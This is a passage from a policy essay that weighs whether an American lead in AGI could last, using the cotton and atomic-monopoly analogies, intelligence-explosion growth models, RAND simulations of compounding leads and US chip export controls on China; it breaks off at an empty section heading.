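In cotton, Britain kept its lead for generations after the technology had spread. Lancashire still had about 46 per cent of the world's cotton spindles in 1903, the same share as in 1850, even though its wages were six times Japan's and nine times China's. Crafts attributes this to the concentration of suppliers, experienced workers and marketing expertise around its mills, which competitors could not simply buy. This is encouraging for supporters of the New '90s, because it means an early lead can grow into an advantage that no longer depends on secrecy. But Lancashire built its cluster by selling to the whole world, and a government that restricts access to AGI gives up part of the world market.

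Industrial power brought Britain political power mostly over countries that had not industrialised. Steam-powered gunboats helped it defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42. Near the height of its lead, however, Britain could not stop Prussia and Austria from taking two duchies from Denmark in 1864, although its prime minister had publicly hinted at support for the Danes. Prussia was well behind Britain in industry, but it had a large modern army close to the duchies.

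### Building and guarding the bomb

The American atomic monopoly came much closer to what RAND describes. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, belonged to the government and was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president in April 1945.

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and he needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans did not know this. Secrecy on both sides makes a leader likely to misjudge its rivals, and can push it to go faster than their progress requires.

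The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its principal author, Senator Brien McMahon, gave control of nuclear weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It made the government the owner of all weapons-usable nuclear material and barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. The Act thus centralised development both within the United States and internationally.

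The ban on sharing applied even to Britain, the closest ally of the United States. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and British leaders thought they had an agreement to continue working together. The British government was unwilling to depend on an American monopoly, and in January 1947 it secretly decided to make its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

The American atomic stockpile during the monopoly was also smaller than most people realised. Official figures for these years became public only in 1993, and they are lower than those in another widely used series.

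| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs, Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| American bombs, Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

The historian David Alan Rosenberg gives the same numbers as the Department of Energy for the middle of 1946, 1947 and 1948, so the date of the count may explain some of the difference. He also found that none of the fifty bombs in the stockpile in July 1948 was assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them.

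Very few officials knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), McMahon, who had written the law on atomic energy, complained that he could not tell whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". He thought such secrecy raised a fundamental problem for democratic government. If a state guarded AGI as closely, the legislators who are supposed to oversee the technology would not know what it could do.

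### How Moscow caught up in four years

The United States tested its first atomic device on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, a lag of about 49 months.

Espionage shortened the American atomic monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory as part of the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

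That is a modest gain from stealing a nearly complete design. The Soviet programme still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, none of which Fuchs could supply. It also learned a lot legally, because the US government published a general account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945. The attack on Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that an atomic bomb worked.

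American forecasts of the Soviet bomb varied widely. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned the secretary of war that another country could catch up within three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take the Soviet Union as long as twenty, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore and the industry to process it. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the test, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

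Bush and Conant assumed that foreign scientists were competent and that the physics was available to everyone. Groves had more secret information than almost anyone, but he judged the Soviet Union by what it seemed to lack in 1945. The Soviets then found uranium in occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia as well as at home. Analysts estimating how far China trails in AI can make the same mistake if they treat today's shortages as permanent.

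### The attempt to turn the monopoly into a treaty

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch had revised an earlier State Department draft to call for swift punishment of violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

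The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then negotiate inspection. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

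The order of the steps mattered because the knowledge of how to build bombs would remain after the bombs were gone. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans could have resumed production, and the Soviet Union would have been years behind. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its advantage before it could check whether anyone else was cheating.

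Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he seems very unlikely to have accepted foreign inspectors. The United States also kept building bombs while it negotiated over its plan, and tested two in the Pacific in July 1946. A leader in AGI that offered to share the benefits under its own supervision would face the same difficulty, because its rivals would have to accept a weaker position before they knew whether it would keep its promises.

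### Preventive war and the Berlin blockade

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. Supporters argued that war with Moscow was likely anyway and that the United States would never again be able to fight it without suffering atomic attack.

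The moral objection to preventive war was that it would kill huge numbers of Soviet civilians over something their government had not yet done. The practical objection was that it might not work. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still overrun much of Western Europe. Planners would also have needed to locate the Soviet atomic facilities, about which American intelligence knew little. NSC-68, a strategy paper prepared for Truman in 1950, rejected preventive war on both moral and military grounds.

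The monopoly had little visible effect on smaller disputes. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, to Britain, but these had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

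Fear of atomic war may be one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft during the Berlin airlift. The bomb may also have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, though there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one. But the monopoly clearly did not let Washington dictate terms. Few people believed that the United States would destroy Moscow over access to Berlin, and the Soviet army could have retaliated against American allies if it had tried.

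The American advantage also outlasted the Soviet test. *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, a table circulated by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 369 American warheads and five Soviet ones in 1950. Even so, any American plan to attack now had to allow for the loss of an American or allied city. For some kinds of power, having a few working weapons matters more than matching the leader's total.

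### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Comparisons between AI and the bomb are common in American policy debates, including calls for a new Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons argues that these comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. One difference she cites is that only the US president can order a nuclear launch, whereas the heads of AI companies decide when to release their models to the public, a step with no nuclear equivalent. Any harm comes later, when many users apply a model to purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

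Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals so much responsibility, and that warning also applies to the New '90s. Government control would take the decision from a few executives but could give it to even fewer officials.

AI also differs from the atomic bomb in how its development is funded. The Manhattan Project had no customers or shareholders, so Washington could have closed it without hurting the economy. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, points out that private wealth and elaborate financing now drive AI. A government that restricted sales would threaten the revenue that pays for the research, and investors would resist. In this respect, AI companies are more like the British machine makers who wanted foreign customers than like the scientists at Los Alamos.

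AI is also easier to copy than either of the earlier technologies. The Soviet Union still needed years of industrial work after stealing a bomb design, and the spinning mule in Philadelphia needed a mechanic who understood it. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run them. An AGI could also explain its own operation, so craft knowledge would protect an AI lead less than it protected Britain's. Chips are the one input that can't be copied as a file, which is partly why export controls on them matter.

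The analogy may also understate what a lead in AI could do. Atomic bombs were too extreme to be useful in most disputes. AI can help a government break into a network, design a better drone or deny a valuable service to an unfriendly country, without threatening to destroy a city. The leading country could apply that pressure far more often and more credibly than the United States could with its bombs in 1948. But a monopoly on AGI might end without a clear signal. There may be no equivalent of radioactive dust to show that a rival has caught up, and the two sides might disagree about whether it has.

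### Inventing a technology or putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that inventing a technology first matters less than most strategists think. He thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, affect the balance of economic power more than the familiar explanation, in which a country dominates a new, fast-growing industry and collects the profits before others catch up. General-purpose technologies raise productivity across many industries, but only after decades of adaptation, and the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to spread them.

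Ding's main example is the competition to succeed Britain as the leading industrial economy. Germany was ahead in chemistry before 1914 and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States, which took Britain's place, was weaker in much of basic science, but its firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts across a wide range of industries, and its colleges trained many mechanical engineers. He finds a similar pattern in the late twentieth century, when Japan led in several electronics industries but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

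Crafts's figures for steam fit this argument well, because the benefits came long after the invention. Lancashire fits Ding's argument less well, because dominating a single industry brought it lasting advantages, although this did not stop Britain from falling behind overall. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample. AGI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it could do much of the engineering work that slowed their adoption.

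If Ding is right, a one-year lead in creating AGI would matter much less than a lead of several years in using it. The New '90s scenario includes both leads. Yet Ding considers China weaker at spreading technology through its economy than at producing impressive inventions, the reverse of the expert consensus in RAND's earlier paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* His argument also counts against the scenario's central policy, because a government that limits which firms may work with AGI to keep it from foreign rivals also limits how many of its own engineers learn to use it.

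## How a lead in AI research could widen or close

In the New '90s scenario, the United States creates AGI more than a year before anyone else. That lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. The gap in capability between them depends on how much the leader improves in that time, and therefore on whether AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### One lag, three different gaps

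If capability triples each year and a follower makes exactly the same progress as the leader six months later, the leader is always about 1.7 times as capable as the follower, because that is how much capability grows in half a year.

If capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in months and T is a fixed date at which the formula would give infinity, a follower who stays six months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. With 24 months left before T, the leader has reached 1/24 and the follower 1/30, so the leader's AI is 1.25 times as capable. With one month left, the leader has reached 1 and the follower 1/7, so the leader's AI is seven times as capable and the follower's can no longer compete.

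If progress levels off, the follower catches up without doing anything special. The leader runs out of improvements to make, the follower reaches the same point six months later, and the ratio falls towards 1.

| How capability grows | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| Triples each year | 1.7 throughout |
| As 1/(T − t) | 1.25 with 24 months left, 2 with 6 months left, 7 with 1 month left |
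| Triples each year at first, then levels off in an S-curve | 1.7 early on, 1.4 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling, 1.07 two years after that |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. A real follower might go faster than the leader did by copying it, or more slowly because it lacks chips. Governments may also disagree about which curve they are on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a small American lead might compound into a much larger one, but that rivals might expect any American advantage to be temporary.

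The size of the gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Their progress looks linear in Elo, the standard chess rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A ratio of 7 therefore doesn't mean the leader's AI is seven times as useful.

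AI progress is often measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and equate a thousandfold increase with a jump as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. On those figures, a six-month lead is worth about a sixth of such a jump. That would be useful but not enough to dominate the world, so the case for an overwhelming lead depends on progress speeding up.

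### How better AI could speed up AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. Ord describes this loop with an equation that recent studies often use:

dA/dt = k × A^r

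In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant. The exponent r shows how strongly a more capable AI speeds up its own improvement. When r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1 and less time if r is above 1, in which case capability would reach infinity at a finite date, T. When r is 2, capability grows in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the current time.

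The value of r depends on two opposing effects that economists had already studied in ordinary research. More researchers make more discoveries, but they also duplicate one another's work, so progress rises with the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. Meanwhile, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances, at a rate β. If AI can do research as well as people can, doubling its efficiency, A, doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The economists' equation then gives r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

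Researchers often express the same condition in terms of the returns to research, λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Growth accelerates if the returns are above 1. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software (range 0.4 to 3.6) and give about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would cause acceleration.

Progress differs greatly across that range. In the simple case where twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, returns of 0.4 mean that each doubling takes almost three times as long as the one before, and progress soon stalls. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, and with returns of 3.6, about 39 per cent less.

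Even returns of 1.2 would be enough to produce a very large lead if nothing interferes. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites a doubling time of about six months for recent software progress, which automated research might cut to one or two months. Starting from two months, returns of 1.2 would bring a thousandfold improvement in about a year, a second in another four months and a third in less than six weeks more. By then the leader's software would have improved a billionfold, while that of a follower on the same path six months behind would have improved less than five-hundredfold.

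### Training runs, experiments and factories

In that calculation, the third thousandfold improvement takes less time than training one leading model, which takes about three months according to Davidson and colleagues. Developers can improve a finished model faster than that, but probably not a thousandfold.

Ord therefore focuses on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, AI can complete only a finite number of trips before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite by a finite date. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of their own chips in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, with speed reaching infinity after four years. This would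 require the time needed to build a new generation of chips to shrink toward zero.

Ord thinks it plausible that progress will go through several phases. It would start at a human pace, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into very fast exponential growth once the research cycle cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. If capability tripled every month in the fast phase, the leader would be 729 times as capable as a follower six months behind. This ratio would fall once the leader reached the ceiling. The leader would therefore have an enormous advantage for a limited period, and its long-term position would depend on what it did in that time.

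Nobody knows where AI progress will stop. It might continue to the physical limits of computing, or stop much earlier because of the limits of neural networks or a shortage of training data. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that even unlimited effective compute might not help much on other tasks.

A shortage of chips for experiments could prevent acceleration altogether. An AI company that automates its research staff gains millions of workers, but they all need to test their ideas on the same hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that if compute makes up about two thirds of research inputs, this bottleneck cuts the returns to research roughly threefold, to below the 1 needed for acceleration. The central estimate would fall from 1.2 to 0.4. These estimates rely on weak data, and the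 post proposes experiments to improve them, including one that randomly assigns compute budgets to research teams.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where some research tasks still need a human. In this model, research capacity grows only as fast as effective compute grows or the human share of the work shrinks, whichever is slower. A company could make its AI far more efficient and gain little if staff still had to approve each experiment.

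If software alone isn't enough, AI could also help design better chips, and robots could build more of them. Davidson and colleagues treat these as two further feedback loops, each slower than the one before but more likely to sustain acceleration. The table gives the odds for each loop combined with those above it, leaving out regulation and war.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute | Countries likely to be involved |
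|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Training models: months | 50% | A trillionfold | United States |
| Chip technology | Making new chips: many months | 75% | A further millionfold | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 90% | A further hundred-thousandfold on Earth | All of these, plus China, the Gulf states and many others |

The New '90s scenario fits the software loop best because most of the chips and leading developers are in the United States, the loop is fast, and foreigners have little part in it. If acceleration depends on building factories, the advantage shifts towards countries that can build quickly. Davidson and colleagues give China and Saudi Arabia as examples. They also describe a mixed case, in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and industrial growth follows later.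 Followers would then have years to match the leader's software while everyone waited for new factories.

### Reasons to doubt an explosion

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most thorough philosophical critique of the claim that AI, by improving itself, will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered, though he does not call it impossible. Fast growth often stops. For example, a well-known 1960 model wrongly projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

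Thorstad's best-documented argument is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, only because the industry spent vastly more on research.

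The semiconductor figures also support the case that progress would accelerate. Effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, in those 43 years, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, the same number that Davidson and colleagues give for past hardware research. The returns were still far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, as β, so their existence does not settle whether progress would accelerate.

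Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. For chess and Go, this result depends on measuring performance in Elo, which Ord gives as an example of a scale that makes exponential progress look linear. The other three tasks are better evidence for Thorstad, since more accurate forecasts, for example, are what people want from a weather model.

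The bottleneck argument is harder to answer. If AI makes nine tenths of a process instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This would rule out the explosion that Thorstad has in mind, but it would still transform a race between countries. A country that got the speed-up six months before its rival would, in that time, make as much progress as previously took five years. An American lead could therefore become very large without such an explosion, as long as the United States got the speed-up first and its rivals could not copy the results.

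### What the laboratories report

AI now does much of the work in AI companies, but this has not clearly made progress faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) alongside its new model, Argon, and reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

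In an interview a month later, by contrast, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

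The two accounts can both be true. AI may have become a major part of research without yet raising the overall rate of progress, for instance if it makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Four releases in five weeks need not be four generations of progress, since the models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. The October finding deserves more weight because it draws on an index that Google tracked over time, while the other account comes from an interview about a successful product launch, where optimism is likely. But the index measures past progress, so a speed-up that began in the autumn would barely have shown in it.

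The 88 per cent figure shows how much people still do. If that 88 per cent of changes took as long as before and AI made the other 12 per cent instantaneous, coding would be only about 1.14 times faster. The true gain is surely larger, because a programmer who steers an AI works faster than one who types everything. But researchers also spend time waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, and faster coding does little to shorten either.

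Other companies' figures for how much of their code AI writes need the same caution, since DeepMind's share was very high while its progress was steady. Ord cites Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as an example of a developer whose AI helps write the code for new systems. People at several competing companies do take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their involvement is evidence of concern, but not of how fast research is going.

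Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long each cycle of the loop takes, especially for training. These reports would help governments notice acceleration early, although nobody can tell from a short period of rapid growth how long it will last.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might also come to dominate through economic growth alone, without conquering anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether such growth could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. It does not address whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

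Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more labour, and that labour into more output, so growth might speed up as the economy gets larger. Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very much. If it did, a larger economy would pull away from a smaller one, like the leader in the 1/(T − t) example.

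Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, grow in that way, and neither trade with nor copy each other. The larger bloc's share reaches 67 per cent halfway to the date at which its formula gives infinite output, 86 per cent nine tenths of the way there, and 98 per cent when a hundredth of the time remains.

Trade makes it much harder for one country to pull ahead alone. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if the United States has 25 per cent of world output and cuts itself off, the rest of the world can outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either by itself or with its trading partners. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

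An eightfold rise only makes sense for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times 25 per cent is more than the whole world economy. Britain also started from a tiny share of the world's industrial output and never came close to half. The United States and its allies are a more realistic candidate because together they already produce more than half of world output.

The leading bloc would also need things that only outsiders make. If the United States cut off all trade, it would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, has learned. Forethought argues that the leader might accept this, since a temporary loss matters little to an economy that will soon double every year or faster. The leader could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off in order to negotiate terms that preserve its lead.

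Forethought finds the objection that followers can copy the leader most convincing. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the leader's. AGI could even make technology spread faster. An American AI could teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and if several American companies competed for the contract, the Germans would keep most of the profit. Germany would also have the factories and, soon, the robots that build more robots.

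To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history. That would make the country poorer than it could have been but increase its share of the world economy. Forethought doubts that the United States as it is now could coordinate this, and thinks it more likely if a small group seized power or if a group of allies set out to exclude authoritarian countries. The New '90s government has much of the necessary control, but it would have to use it against American companies and friendly democracies.

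A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AI does all the research, no human employees will know the secrets and spies will have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. Such secrecy is plausible for research methods, but it wouldn't protect products that the leader sells abroad, and a small country would have to sell a lot to pay for the chips, energy and raw materials it lacks.

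Allies would have their own reason to hesitate. If 51 out of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might keep the group together, but the smaller members of an American-led bloc would be relying on the United States never to decide to outgrow them too.

Even a country that outgrew all others might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, the others would catch up, as in the S-curve example. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But other countries could anticipate such a claim and would have strong reason to resist while they were still able to.

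A single company might even try to outgrow the rest of the world. If it had a monopoly on the best AI and owned $1 trillion of machines that doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought considers this unlikely, and originally estimated that such machines would take about a year to double just after AGI arrived.

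### When a head start compounds

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models a leading bloc and a following bloc that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. These gaps tend to close as knowledge spreads and the follower invests. But using AI also produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if the product of these two feedbacks' strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. For example, if both gaps would otherwise close at 20 per cent a year, the lead grows when each feedback is just over 20 per cent a year.

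A lead can compound without an intelligence explosion. When hardware is scarce, the leader can use its extra income to buy chips and build data centres faster than the follower can.

RAND ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and head starts of between 3 and 24 months. These are the results for economies in which investment responds quickly to new opportunities:

| Head start | Gap closes eventually | Gap widens, but less than hundredfold after 20 years | Leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
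|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes the eventual gap larger, but it hardly affects whether the gap closes. In the model, that depends on the feedbacks, which are the same for a head start of three months or two years. For a government, extending its lead by a few months may therefore matter less than changing the feedbacks.

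The percentages are not probabilities, because more than 60 per cent of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. RAND drew values for the explosion parameter evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero means that a lead in AI quality is self-reinforcing. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. If followers copied more as they fell further behind, the runaway gaps could level off at a very large size.

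RAND simulated a follower using a strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and acquisition of hardware, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Among simulations that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap, the package prevented that outcome in 93 per cent of those without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. When the follower acted before the gap reached fivefold, the package succeeded in about 25 per cent of those with an explosion.

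## Chip export controls and the gap between American and Chinese models

The New '90s scenario requires other countries to be more than a year behind the United States in creating AGI. China is the only country close enough to put that condition in doubt. The most careful measurements from 2026 put its best released models four to eight months behind the best American ones, so the condition does not currently hold. The US government is trying to lengthen the lag, mainly by denying Chinese companies the chips they need, and in November 2026 it closed one of the largest gaps in its controls.

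### What the controls restrict

In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its best products to China without a licence. The same rules restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. The chip limits covered only products that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The government restricted those versions too in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

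*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the period since 2022 as a gradual tightening "in fits and starts". The largest reversal concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule would have extended licensing to the whole world, with nearly free access for close allies, quotas for most other countries and a ban for China. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of some powerful models. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

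The US government also changed its policy on direct sales. In 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but reversed the decision three months later. That December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets rented computing, which had let Chinese companies use American chips in other countries without importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, normally writes such rules, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a think-tank fellow who had never seen that happen before.

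Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The location of the data centre does not matter, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese.

The rule measures computing by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s, and data centres that operate as a unit count together. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have scored almost three times the threshold. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips below the threshold to test ideas or run a modest service. It might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would work for serving customers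 but is a poor way to train one large model.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. American-owned buyers are exempt. Finally, the rule will make it harder for contract factories to treat a chip from an unapproved designer as unrestricted. That provision addresses an earlier failure. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design firm after one of the firm's chips turned up in a Huawei processor. American rules barred Huawei from buying the chip.

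### Allied suppliers and shares of compute

The United States could not enforce a chip embargo alone. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Japanese companies supply other essential machines and materials. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

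Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can restrict chips made abroad with American technology or software. It has also needed other governments to act. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions on less advanced equipment. Chinese chipmakers had already legally bought many older ASML machines, which they now use to make AI chips.

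This network currently gives the United States an advantage. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that disruptions to the semiconductor supply chain would hurt China more than the United States. But that advantage lasts only as long as allied suppliers keep turning down Chinese money.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of national shares of compute. The United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance of the machines they could identify, and China had 15 per cent. The survey covered at most a fifth of the world's total, Chinese owners have reasons to hide what they have, and the figures are now well over a year old. The shares are also based on where machines are, not who uses them, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian.

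The compute used to train leading models has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. A fivefold difference in compute would therefore put China about a year behind if compute were all that mattered and each country put the same share of it into its best model. China's actual lag is shorter, so Chinese companies must be making up for some of the shortage in other ways.

### How Chinese companies keep up

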